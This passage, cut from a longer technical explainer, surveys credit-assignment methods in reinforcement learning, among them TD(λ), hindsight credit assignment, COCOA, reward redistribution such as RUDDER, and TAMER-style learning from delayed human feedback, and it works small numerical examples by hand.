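| All zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row assigns credit correctly. When the values are accurate, the TD error gives credit only for taking the key, because nothing else in the run changes the robot's expected return. With untrained values, the same setting gives all the credit to a choice of wall in room 5. A $\lambda$ close to 1 helps avoid this mistake early in training, but later it lets luck affect some of the credit given in room 1.

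Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance. More data can make up for variance, but a biased learner may settle on a poor policy however much data it has. They used GAE to teach simulated two-legged robots to run, which took the equivalent of one to two weeks of real time, much longer than a person could sit pressing a button to give feedback.

### What discounting does to distant credit

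In a five-room task, a discount factor of 0.99 hardly matters. The reward comes three steps after the key, and $0.99^3$ is 0.97. If the corridor were longer and the door came 500 steps after the key, the reward would count for

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

or less than 1% of its full size. The key's effect on the return shrinks by a factor of about 150. If the noise from nearby rewards stays the same, the learner needs about 150², or 23,000, times as many runs to detect it.

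A fast robot like the TurtleBot would complete 500 steps in under 17 seconds. Schulman and colleagues point out that discounting effectively drops consequences that come much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps after an action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100 steps, or 3.3 seconds for the TurtleBot.

Researchers accept this loss because discounting also removes the noise from distant rewards. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) describes discounting as a rule of thumb for credit, since each reward reinforces an earlier decision more strongly the closer the two are in time. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 would keep 61% of the reward at 500 steps, but it would also expose the learner to noise from roughly ten times as many steps.

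The fading caused by $\lambda$ is less serious than the fading caused by discounting. A small $\lambda$ introduces bias only while the value estimates are wrong, because accurate estimates pass the credit back the rest of the way, as they did in the fourth row of the table. Discounting shrinks the values themselves, so better estimates don't restore the lost credit. Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ in practice was much lower than the best $\gamma$.

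### Asking whether a decision mattered

Harutyunyan and colleagues object that TD(λ) uses time as a stand-in for relevance. They propose asking how much more likely it is that the agent took a particular action once the outcome is known.

In the five-room task, suppose we see the robot in room 5 with the key. It must have taken the key in room 2, so the probability of that choice given the outcome is 1, while the robot's policy gave it a probability of 0.5. The *hindsight ratio* is therefore 1/0.5 = 2. For leaving the key, the ratio is 0/0.5 = 0. For walking along the left wall in room 1, it is 0.5/0.5 = 1, because that choice doesn't affect whether the robot reaches room 5 with the key. A ratio above 1 means the action made the outcome more likely, and a ratio of 1 means it was irrelevant.

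The central formula of hindsight credit assignment uses these ratios to weight the later rewards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a \mid s, s_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\;r_{t+k}\Big]$$

The numerator $h_k(a \mid s, s_{t+k})$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given the state it reached $k$ steps later. The average is over all runs that start in $s$ and follow the policy, including those in which the agent took a different action. In the example, half the runs end in a reward of 1, so taking the key has an action value of ½ × 2 = 1 and leaving it has a value of ½ × 0 = 0. Each wall in room 1 gets ½ × 1 = 0.5, which equals the value of the room, so its advantage is zero. These values are correct, and apart from any discounting, the formula does not depend on how recent a decision was. Every successful run also changes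 the estimates for both options, since it counts against leaving the key as well as in favour of taking it.

The formula is exact if the hindsight probabilities are exact. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that the learner usually has to estimate them. Harutyunyan and colleagues train a classifier that takes an earlier state and a later one and guesses which action the agent took in the earlier state. This is ordinary supervised learning, and all the examples come from the agent's own records.

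They tested the idea on a task called Delayed Effect, which resembles the five rooms. The first decision determines whether the run ends in a reward or a penalty, but the states in between look the same either way. A method that bootstrapped from those states failed to learn, for the same reason that TD learning fails when the robot can't tell whether it has the key. Monte Carlo returns worked until the researchers added random rewards along the way, then did worse as the noise grew. State-based hindsight credit assignment performed best with this noise, because it could learn that the first decision had no effect on the random rewards.

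In a second task, each state offered a shortcut straight to the goal. An agent that rarely took the shortcut had few examples of it, so ordinary estimates of the shortcut's advantage were poor. The hindsight estimates were more accurate because the agent also learned about the shortcut from runs where it took the long way. Both tasks used chains of only about three to five steps, so it is unclear how well the method would scale.

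### Taking luck out of the baseline

A related approach improves the baseline by using information that arrives after the decision. Suppose a lottery at the end of the corridor adds or subtracts 3 points at random. A robot that took the key ends with 4 or −2 points, and a robot that left the key ends with 3 or −3. With the ordinary baseline of 0.5, the credit for taking the key is +3.5 or −2.5, depending on the lottery. If the learner instead subtracts the average return of runs with the same lottery result, the credit is +0.5 every time.

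*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) develops baselines of this kind, which estimate what a different action would have achieved with outside factors held fixed. They give unbiased estimates of the policy gradient with less variance. The information in the baseline has to be chosen carefully. The lottery result is safe to use because it reveals nothing about the key, but a baseline that also included whether the door had opened would subtract the effect the learner is trying to measure.

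### Contribution analysis

Meulemans and colleagues found a serious weakness in using later states for hindsight. Suppose the robot picks up dust from whichever wall it walks along, and the dust is visible in its camera images. By room 5, the state reveals every earlier choice of wall. The hindsight probability of the wall the robot chose in room 1 is then 1, its ratio is 2, and the choice of wall gets as much credit as the key. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a simplified version of the method becomes identical to REINFORCE. Camera images and other detailed observations come close to meeting this condition.

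Their alternative, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis or COCOA, asks whether the agent would still have got the reward if it had acted differently. It replaces the later state with a rewarding outcome $u$, which can be the reward itself or a description of the object that produced it:

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{p(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

If the door opened, the coefficient is +1 for taking the key, −1 for leaving it, and 0 for either wall in room 1, regardless of the dust the robot has collected.

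The researchers tested COCOA on a longer version of the same problem. The agent could pick up a key at the first step, then passed apples of varying value, and 100 steps later reached a door with a treasure behind it. With exact coefficients, COCOA solved the task almost immediately and did as well as a method given perfect action values. State-based hindsight with exact probabilities did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA also learned faster than the other methods when neural networks had to estimate everything, and it kept most of its performance as the researchers moved the door further away.

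In one variation, they gave an apple the same value as the treasure. The version of COCOA that used only the size of the reward got noticeably worse, because it could no longer tell the two apart. A teacher's "good" button creates the same problem, because every press has the same value. The version of COCOA that learned to recognise the rewarding object still did well, and a learner with a human teacher would need similar information about what was happening when the teacher pressed the button.

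*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with COCOA, which credits each immediate reward to the action just before it, whether or not that action affected it. In the paper's Umbrella task, only the first of 50 decisions matters, and it changes the final reward by just 0.04. Every step before the final reward gives a random reward of −0.08 or +0.12, so most of what COCOA learns from is noise, even when its hindsight probabilities are perfect. The corrected method, R-HCA, also applies the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards and learned much faster.

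Ramesh and colleagues then tested when hindsight helps. In a game called Planned Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit, but the paddle freezes after a set number of steps. When rewards were very noisy and the paddle froze after four of the 39 steps, a standard actor-critic method failed almost completely, while the hindsight method, R-HCA, did well. With less noise, the actor-critic method was the best at nearly every freezing point. It also clearly won on Lunar Lander, a standard task in which useful rewards closely follow the actions. The researchers suspect that hindsight did badly there because each reward combined several factors, such as speed and tilt, making it hard to tell which action was responsible. The hindsight model also has to keep learning as the policy changes, because its probabilities depend on how the agent behaves.

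The benefit therefore seems to depend on both a long gap between decision and outcome and noisy rewards in between. A single human verdict at the end of a long run comes after a long gap but with no rewards along the way, so these experiments don't show how much hindsight would help in that case. Recent work such as *TreeHCA* (2026) has begun to apply the hindsight ratio to language-model agents that work over many turns. RUDDER and similar methods instead split the final reward into a score for each step before the policy learns from it.

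### When the reward is logged late

All these methods try to identify which decision caused an outcome, and they assume the learner already knows what the outcome was and when it happened. Pignatelli and colleagues adopt the usual formulation, in which the reward at each step is a function of the current state and action. A human teacher's signal can break this assumption just by arriving late.

Suppose the robot walks through the five rooms repeatedly without a break, and the log records each reward three steps late. The reward for a successful run then appears in room 3 of the next run. If the learner treats each run as a separate episode, the return from room 2 depends on whether the robot took the key in the previous run, not on what it does in the current one. For the coin-tossing robot, taking the key and leaving it both have an average return of 0.5, so taking the key appears to have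 an advantage of zero, and more data only reduces the uncertainty around this wrong estimate.

The credit goes to the wrong decision. The value estimates settle at 0.5 for rooms 1 to 3 and 0 for rooms 4 and 5. After a successful run, the TD error in room 3 of the next run is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and after a failure it is −0.5. With the correct timing, taking or leaving the key would have produced errors of this size in room 2. Instead, the errors occur in room 3, where they push the robot toward one wall or the other for no good reason.

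Treating all the runs as one continuous stream helps only some of the methods. One-step TD learning still learns nothing about the key decision, because room 1 looks the same whether or not a reward is on its way, so the value estimates can't pass credit back beyond it. Eligibility traces can still credit the key decision, but the signal is weaker. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and almost no discounting, the trace for that decision is about $0.8^6 = 0.26$ when the reward appears, compared with $0.8^3 = 0.51$ if the timing had been right. With half the signal, the learner needs about four times as many runs to reach the same confidence. The previous run's reward also adds noise, because it now arrives one step after each decision about the key.

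Hindsight methods also have this problem. A model that uses data from only one run cannot infer anything about the key from the reward in room 3. It could learn across runs that a reward predicts the key decision six steps earlier, as long as it used the reward for this and not the state, because the state in which the late reward appears contains no trace of the earlier key.

*Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) studies agents whose observations and rewards both arrive a fixed number of steps late. When the delay is known, a standard remedy is to add the agent's most recent actions to its description of the state. Similarly, the robot could remember whether it had the key at the end of the last run, so that room 1 after a success would count as a different state from room 1 after a failure.

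When the learner has to remember its actions, each step of delay multiplies the number of possible states by the number of actions. With two actions, a three-step delay means eight times as many states, and a delay of 24 steps, the slowest ordinary reaction for the TurtleBot, means about 17 million times as many. Lee and colleagues reduce this growth by merging histories that imply the same current state. In an environment with no randomness, their bound on the data needed is of the same order as without any delay.

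If only the rewards are late, it is simpler to move each one back three steps in the log before learning from it. This works if the delay is fixed, but not if it ranges from one to five steps, as it did for the Mountain Car trainers. Monte Carlo learning on the five-room task can tolerate some error, because a reward that lands anywhere from room 2 to room 5 of the correct run still counts toward the key. Too large a correction puts the reward in room 1, before the robot has reached the key, and too small a correction leaves it in the next run. No single correction works for every delay, because there are five possible delays and only four acceptable rooms.

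## Splitting a total score into a score for each step

When a teacher gives one score for a whole run, the learner can try to estimate a score for each step. It fits a function $\hat R(s,a)$ that scores each action in each state, so that the scores in a run add up to the teacher's total. It then trains the policy on these scores as if they were ordinary rewards. Researchers call this *reward redistribution*.

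Efroni and colleagues' regression already did this with a table of states and actions. Larger tasks need a neural network with adjustable numbers $\theta$, but the loss is similar:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_t \hat R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the total for run $\tau$, and the average covers all the recorded runs.

### Three runs worked by hand

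Suppose a robot that follows a ball can only drive forward or spin on the spot. A teacher scores three runs of four steps each.

| Run | Forward steps | Spins | Teacher's total | Fitted total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | +2 |

Let $f$ be the score for a forward step and $p$ the score for a spin. The sum of squared errors is

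$$(5-3f-p)^2 + (-1-f-3p)^2 + (5-2f-2p)^2$$

It is smallest where its slope in both $f$ and $p$ is zero, which gives two equations:

$$14f + 10p = 24, \qquad 10f + 14p = 12$$

The least-squares solution is $f = 2.25$ and $p = -0.75$. No pair of values fits all three totals exactly. Values of 2 and −1 would fit runs A and B but miss run C by 3, for a squared error of 9, while the least-squares values have a total squared error of 6. The robot now gets +2.25 immediately after each forward step and −0.75 immediately after each spin.

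But a function can fit every total perfectly without helping the learner. In the five-room task, one such function gives 1 for leaving room 5 with the key and 0 for everything else, which is just the original delayed reward. The methods below differ mainly in which of the many fitting functions they select.

### RUDDER: rewarding changes in a prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a network to predict a run's total at every step. They use an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of it. The score for a step is the change in the prediction:

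$$r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}$$

In the five-room task, a perfect prediction of the total score is 0.5 after room 1, whichever wall the robot chose. The prediction rises to 1 if the robot takes the key or falls to 0 if it leaves the key, then stays constant. The five scores are therefore 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 if the robot takes the key, and 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0 and 0 if it doesn't. The key decision immediately gets credit for its full effect, so the learner only has to average the immediate scores for each option, without passing any credit back.

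Apart from the 0.5 in room 1, these are the TD errors that an accurate critic would give. Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tried using the LSTM as a critic, but its early predictions varied too much with luck. RUDDER can work with less accurate predictions, because errors shared by two successive predictions cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

The network can still fail to credit the important step. By room 5 the state shows whether the robot has the key, so the network could predict the total from the last state alone and give the last step all the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this *explaining away*. To discourage it, they give the network the changes between successive states. The key's status changes only in room 2, so the network has to store that change to use it in predicting the total.

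One test of RUDDER used a grid task called Trace-Back, where only the first two of 20 moves matter. The best opening loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end. RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes to learn it, while Q-learning with eligibility traces needed about 187,000. Several other methods kept the original reward and added hints based on RUDDER's redistribution. The best of these needed about 36,000 episodes.

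The researchers also added RUDDER to PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and trained it on 52 Atari games. RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 games and plain PPO on 23. The gains were large on four games the researchers chose for their long delays. For example, the score rose from 56 to 192 in Bowling and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest. But in Hero it fell from 32,383 to 15,068, which the researchers attribute to the network misplacing rewards.

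### Sampling steps to make the fit affordable

Computing the least-squares loss for a 1,000-step run requires evaluating the network 1,000 times, once per step, to fit a single total. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) instead pick $K$ of the run's $T$ steps at random, add up their scores and multiply by $T/K$ to estimate the sum over all $T$ steps.

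In run A, picking one step and multiplying by four gives 9 for a forward step or −3 for a spin. The average is 6, which matches the fitted total, but each guess is far off. The average squared error is 28, of which 1 comes from the fitted total being wrong and 27 from the variation between samples. Training on samples therefore adds a penalty for scores that vary within a run:

$$L_{\text{sampled}} = L + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[T^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{t}\big(\hat R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\Big]$$

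The penalty disappears when $K = T$. With 64 steps sampled from 1,000, its weight is about 1.5% of what it is at $K = 1$.

This side effect is useful because it favours functions that spread the credit out. Among the functions that fit the five-room totals exactly, the one with the least variation gives 0.1 for either wall in room 1. It gives 0.225 for taking the key and for each later step with it, and −0.025 for leaving the key and for each later step without it. Taking the key now immediately scores 0.25 more than leaving it, and the rest of the benefit follows over the next three steps.

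Too much smoothing blurs the differences in credit between steps. With $K = 1$, a step's score is the average total of the runs it appeared in, divided by the number of steps. On the three robot runs, this gives +1 for driving forward and +0.5 for spinning. Spinning looks good because it also happened in good runs. An older method, IRCR, spreads credit in essentially this way.

Ren and colleagues tested their method on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies learn to run or hop. Each attempt lasted up to 1,000 steps, with the reward only at the end. The method generally beat RUDDER, IRCR and two other baselines in learning curves averaged over 30 training runs. It also did better on most tasks with the variance penalty than without it. Sampling more than 64 steps helped noticeably only on HalfCheetah, where attempts never end early.

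### Letting similar steps share the correction

*Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) replaced the single score for each step with a probability distribution. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) extended this method to link the steps. A *Gaussian process* is a probability model of an unknown function in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A formula called the *kernel* sets how quickly the outputs' similarity fades as inputs become less alike.

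The method gives each step a target equal to the total minus the current scores of all the other steps. In run A, the target is 1.25 for a forward step and −1.75 for the spin. Each target is 1 below the current score because the current scores overestimate the run's total by 1. The error is the same for every step in a run, so the kernel affects how the method divides the correction. If two of three steps are almost identical, each gets about half the correction that the third one gets. A long stretch of near-identical driving therefore counts roughly as one step. Plain least squares is the special case with no links between steps and no noise.

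On four MuJoCo tasks, the method's learning curves beat those of IRCR, of Ren and colleagues' method, and of SAC, a standard actor-critic algorithm trained directly on the totals. The improvement was most striking on HalfCheetah. However, each method had only five training runs, and Xiao and Yu chose these tasks because they considered some others unsuitable for modelling such links. The kernel that did best on three of the tasks did worst on the fourth, Walker2d.

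*Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-Existent* (2019) had already used a Gaussian process to infer step rewards in nine games. In seven of them, the resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on the true step rewards.

### Scores for stretches shorter than a run

Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, study runs in which each segment, or "bag", has its own total score. Their Reward Bag Transformer scores each step using both the earlier and the later steps in its bag. It also learns to predict the next state, which improved the results.

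The table shows average scores on four MuJoCo tasks after a million steps of training. The bags were 25 to 200 steps long, with gaps or overlaps of up to ten steps.

| Task | SAC on bag totals | IRCR | Ren and colleagues' method | Reward Bag Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 369 | 2,272 | 5,123 |
| Hopper | 318 | 3,353 | 2,184 | 3,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 788 | 10,854 | 9,710 | 11,282 |
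| Walker2d | 193 | 4,145 | 3,537 | 4,983 |

Even crude redistribution was much better than none. Ren and colleagues' method did worse than IRCR on three of the four tasks, although it had usually done better in their own experiments, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend on the set-up. With bags of 100 to 200 steps and larger gaps, its score on Walker2d fell to 331, while the Reward Bag Transformer scored 5,202.

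### When the best policy stays the best

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistribution keeps the same best policies if it leaves every run's total unchanged, because every policy then has the same expected return as before. Even a poor split preserves the best policies under this condition, though it may slow learning. RUDDER meets the condition by adding a correction at the end of each run, equal to the actual total minus the scores already given. Tang and colleagues prove a matching result for bags whose totals equal the sum of the new step scores.

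Ren and colleagues' method and the Gaussian-process method train the policy on the fitted function without this correction. This is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if the function ranks policies correctly, including policies that produce runs the agent hasn't tried yet.

With discounting, redistribution can also change which policy is best. Suppose one 50-step run earns a total of 10 and another earns 12, both received at the last step. The second run is better at any discount factor. If redistribution moves the 10 to the first step of its run but leaves the 12 where it is, a discount factor of 0.99 makes the runs worth 10 and 7.3, so the learner prefers the worse run. RUDDER's guarantee assumes no discounting, but the other methods train their policies with SAC, which normally discounts.

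### Totals that are not sums

Suppose a teacher scores a run by its best moment. Runs with no tricks, one trick and two tricks get 0, 5 and 5. The least-squares score for a trick is 3, so ten tricks in one run appear to be worth 30. The learner will prefer them to a difficult stunt that fills the whole run and gets an 8 from the teacher.

When the agent tries the ten tricks and gets only 5, refitting lowers the score for a trick to about 0.6. The stunt is then the better choice, although a single trick is now badly underrated. An agent that learns from a fixed set of old runs never gets this correction.

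Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, tested several totals of this kind, including one dominated by the highest step rewards. Methods that assume a plain sum did much worse on them. The researchers' model also learns each step's weight in the total. It gave the most weight to the steps with the highest rewards, and it matched the best older methods when the total was a plain sum. All the scores in these experiments came from formulas rather than people.

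Some methods don't assume that the total score is a sum of step scores. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (2021) assumes only that earlier steps in a segment don't change which of two continuations is better. Even this assumption fails in Early and colleagues' task with the key and the treasure. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier.

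### Steps that merely accompany success

Suppose a robot beeps whenever it grips an object, and each grip adds 4 to the teacher's total. As with the Bowling player's position and spin, the totals don't determine how to divide the 4 between the grip and the beep, and a fitting method that penalizes large scores will give 2 to each. If the robot can also beep without gripping, it will then get 20 for ten useless beeps. A teacher's score of zero for a run of beeps would reveal the mistake, but only if the robot tries such a run while the teacher is there to score it.

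For learners with a fixed set of recorded runs, Xu and colleagues subtract a penalty from each step's fitted score, with larger penalties for more uncertain scores. Beeping alone would get a large penalty because no recorded run separates it from gripping. When each total is the sum of its step scores and the task has a suitable linear form, they prove that the loss compared with the best policy is at most proportional to $H^3/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ runs of $H$ steps. If runs are twice as long, the learner needs 64 times as many to keep the same bound. The number actually needed may be lower, since this is only an upper bound on the loss.

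### How many scores a person could give

In the game and MuJoCo experiments, a program computed the total scores exactly and without using any human time. The table shows estimates of how long a person would need to provide the same number of scores, assuming 30 seconds to watch and score a full MuJoCo run and 5 seconds for a segment or a short grid run. The Atari figure is the playing time at 60 frames a second.

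| Experiment | Scores needed | Teacher's time |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER on Trace-Back | about 1,050 | 1.5 hours |
| MuJoCo, one total per run | at least 1,000 | 8 hours |
| MuJoCo, segments of 100 steps | 10,000 | 14 hours |
| MuJoCo, segments of 25 steps | 40,000 | 56 hours |
| RUDDER on one Atari game | at least 1,850 | 926 hours |

The MuJoCo rows assume a million steps of training, as in both of Tang and colleagues' papers. In a one-hour session, a teacher could score about 120 full runs or 720 segments. The 120 runs are about an eighth of the number used in the MuJoCo experiments with one total per run, and the 720 segments are less than a fiftieth of the number used in those with 25-step segments. A small team could produce a thousand totals in a day or two, but these would be rough impressions instead of exact sums, so the learner would probably need more of them.

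People may find a simple verdict easier to give than a number, although it is less informative. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* that an agent can learn from one "good" or "bad" per run if the verdicts follow a known type of probability model.

A teacher could also save time by demonstrating the task. Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest adding expert runs to the LSTM's training data, so that it can recognise important actions before the agent finds them by chance. The fitted function could also score runs that the teacher never watches, as reward models trained on human comparisons do.

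## Matching a late signal to the decision it was about

A button press during a run records when the trainer reacted, which a final score doesn't. The learner's decision that prompted the press probably came a fraction of a second earlier, or a few seconds earlier if the trainer waited for a result. TAMER, Knox and Stone's training method, uses this timing to give each recent step a share of the credit. Later systems have kept this idea but changed how the learner uses the shares.

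### Predicting what the trainer will press

TAMER stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone suppose that the trainer has a rule in mind, $H(s,a)$, for how good or bad each action is in each state. The agent learns an estimate of this rule, $\hat H(s,a)$, and takes the action with the highest estimate. This is *supervised learning*, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples. Here each example is a state and an action, and the label is the trainer's press.

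In Knox and Stone's experiments, the estimate was a weighted sum of features, $\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The features $\phi$ for Tetris described how a placement would change the board. When a press $h$ arrives in a slow task like this, the agent compares it with the prediction for its last action and adjusts the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - w\cdot\phi(s,a)\big)\,\phi(s,a)$$

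If the prediction was 0.2 and the trainer presses "good", worth +1, the error is 0.8 and the prediction rises. The rule looks like a TD update without the estimate for the next state, so it has the same effect as a discount factor of zero. This is reasonable only because the trainer has already considered the consequences.

The agent will choose correctly as long as its predictions rank the actions in each state in the right order, even if a small step size and few presses leave those predictions well short of the trainer's real opinions.

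The agent also needs little random exploration. If it keeps making a bad move, the trainer keeps pressing "bad" until the prediction for that move falls below that of another, which the agent then tries. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in both of their tasks, though they note that it could fail if the trainer doesn't know about a better action. The method also depends on the punishment being assigned to the right action, because a "bad" assigned to the following move can drive the agent away from a good choice.

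### Turning a delay into shares of credit

Suppose a press arrives now. The most recent step began $t_1$ seconds ago, the one before it $t_2$ seconds ago, and so on, so step $i$ lasted from $t_i$ to $t_{i-1}$ seconds ago, with $t_0 = 0$. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer was reacting to exactly one step. They also choose a *delay distribution* $f(x)$, the probability density of a lag of $x$ seconds between a step and the press about it.

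The press was about step $i$ if the lag was between $t_{i-1}$ and $t_i$. The step's credit is the probability of that:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

The credits add up to 1 because the lag must fall within some step.

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated every lag from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. The density is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second inside that range and zero outside it. The table gives the credits when steps last 150 milliseconds and the press arrives just as a step ends.

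| Step | Seconds before the press | Time inside the 0.2–0.6 s range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 s | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The latest step gets no credit because nobody could have reacted to it yet. If the press had come halfway through a step, the last five steps would have received credits of 0, 0.06, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.19, latest first. With two-second steps, a press one second into a step gives that step all the credit, so the formula matters only when the agent acts quickly.

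The formula uses only timing. If the car does something obviously foolish half a second before a "bad" press and behaves sensibly just before and after, the foolish step gets no more credit than a neighbouring step of the same length. A fuller calculation would also account for how likely each step was to provoke that press, which the agent could partly judge from its own predictions.

### Where the delay distribution comes from

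Under a flat distribution, lags of 0.21 and 0.59 seconds are equally likely and a lag of 0.61 seconds is impossible. Knox and Stone illustrate their formula with a smoother alternative, a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 0.28 seconds, which rises quickly to a peak and then falls off in a long tail. If we start this curve at 0.2 seconds, the four steps in the table get credits of 0, 0.05, 0.17 and 0.19, and the remaining 58% goes to earlier steps. The choice of distribution therefore makes a considerable difference to which step is reinforced. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid this choice by assuming a single fixed delay.

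Knox and Stone took the minimum of 0.2 seconds from a 1984 study by William Hockley, who measured how long people needed to search for an item in a display or in their memory. Hockley also found that adding items to the display delayed even the fastest responses, while adding items to remember hardly changed the fastest responses but made the slow ones slower.

This suggests that the delay distribution should depend on what the trainer has to judge. Hockley's participants also knew that every trial required an answer, whereas a trainer first has to decide whether the behaviour deserves a response. The lower end of the assumed range seems safe, but laboratory searches provide little evidence about the slowest presses. If trainers' lags spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, a third of the Mountain Car presses would be about moments outside the assumed range, which the formula would give no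 credit.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

The nine Tetris trainers and nineteen Mountain Car trainers knew nothing about the agents' features or learning method, and at least a quarter of each group couldn't program. Each Tetris trainer practised on two agents before training the one used in the results. By the third game, these agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game. One earlier method that also learned step by step cleared about 5 lines by then and reached its peak of 50 only after 120 games. Methods that searched directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in the first hundred games or more.

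In Mountain Car, each person trained three agents for twenty episodes apiece, and Knox and Stone counted only the last two agents. They compared the results with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a method that learns action values from the built-in reward using eligibility traces. They tuned one version to do well over three episodes and the other over twenty. The human-trained agents reached the goal faster on average than the three-episode version throughout. They also beat the twenty-episode version for about the first five episodes, then performed about as well as it did. The five best trainers' agents stayed ahead of both versions, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the twenty-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

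Mountain Car is the only one of these tests that needed the credit formula, since Tetris trainers could judge each placement. Knox and Stone didn't run Mountain Car without the formula or with a different delay, so the experiment supports the method as a whole, not the formula in particular. The task also tolerates small errors in assigning credit, because a car that is building momentum usually keeps the same thrust for many steps, and crediting a neighbouring step then does little harm.

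### Fitting the average or fitting every step

Once the learner has the credits, it can use them in two quite different ways. TAMER makes one prediction for the whole window, the credit-weighted average of its predictions for the steps, and compares that with the press:

$$\text{error} = h - \sum_i c_i\,\hat H(s_i,a_i), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\cdot\text{error}\cdot\sum_i c_i\,\phi(s_i,a_i)$$

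Deep TAMER, which Warnell and colleagues built for learning from screen images, instead compares the press with every step separately. The credit determines how much each comparison counts:

$$L = \sum_i c_i\,\big(\hat H(s_i,a_i) - h\big)^2$$

If a simple model starts with predictions of zero, the first press changes it in the same direction under either rule. After that, TAMER stops adjusting when the average prediction over the window matches the press, even if the individual predictions differ widely, while Deep TAMER keeps moving the prediction for every step in the window toward the value of the press.

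Suppose each press gives equal credit to four steps. The agent makes four good moves and the trainer presses "good", worth +1. The agent then makes three good moves and a bad one, and the trainer responds to the bad one by pressing "bad", worth −1. The table shows the values that best fit these two presses if the agent keeps one prediction for each kind of move.

| Method | Good move | Bad move |
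|---|---|---|
| TAMER, fitting the average | +1 | −7 |
| Deep TAMER, fitting every step | +0.14 | −1 |

TAMER assigns no blame to the good moves, but to do so it has to give the bad move a value of −7. It treats the second press as the average value of four moves, three of which were worth +1, although the trainer meant the press for only one move. Deep TAMER gives each kind of move the average of the presses that covered it, so the good move loses most of its value for occurring near the bad one. Both methods still rank the two moves correctly here. Splitting a total score involves the same choice between regression and averaging.

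### One bad move among 76

The blurring is greater in Bowling because Warnell and colleagues assumed that the lag could be anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds. At 20 frames a second, this range covers 3.8 × 20 = 76 steps, and each step gets a credit of 1/76, or 0.013. The trainers pressed a button about once every 25 steps, so each step receives credit from about three presses.

Suppose the player spins the ball the wrong way and the trainer presses "bad", while the other two presses that cover the spin are both "good". The average for the spin is

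$$\frac{-1 + 1 + 1}{3} \approx +0.33,$$

which would make it look like a fairly good move. About 24 neighbouring steps fall under exactly the same three presses, so they get exactly the same average. Another 50 or so steps also have the "bad" counted against them. Nothing in this stretch of play distinguishes the spin from the moves around it.

The player has to learn the difference from other throws. If it makes the wrong spin once every thousand steps and the trainer otherwise presses "good", ordinary moves average about +0.95 while the spin stays at +0.33. The spin therefore ranks below ordinary moves, which is all the player needs. But if it makes the same mistake every 75 steps, each step falls under one "bad" and two "good" presses, so every average is +0.33 however long the trainer continues.

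Deep TAMER predicts feedback from the screen image as well as the action, so it can compare moves in the same situation, which helps somewhat. When the ball is halfway down the lane, Deep TAMER compares a wrong spin only with the other actions available at that moment. But a player that always takes its highest-rated action has nothing to compare that action with until feedback makes it switch.

### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

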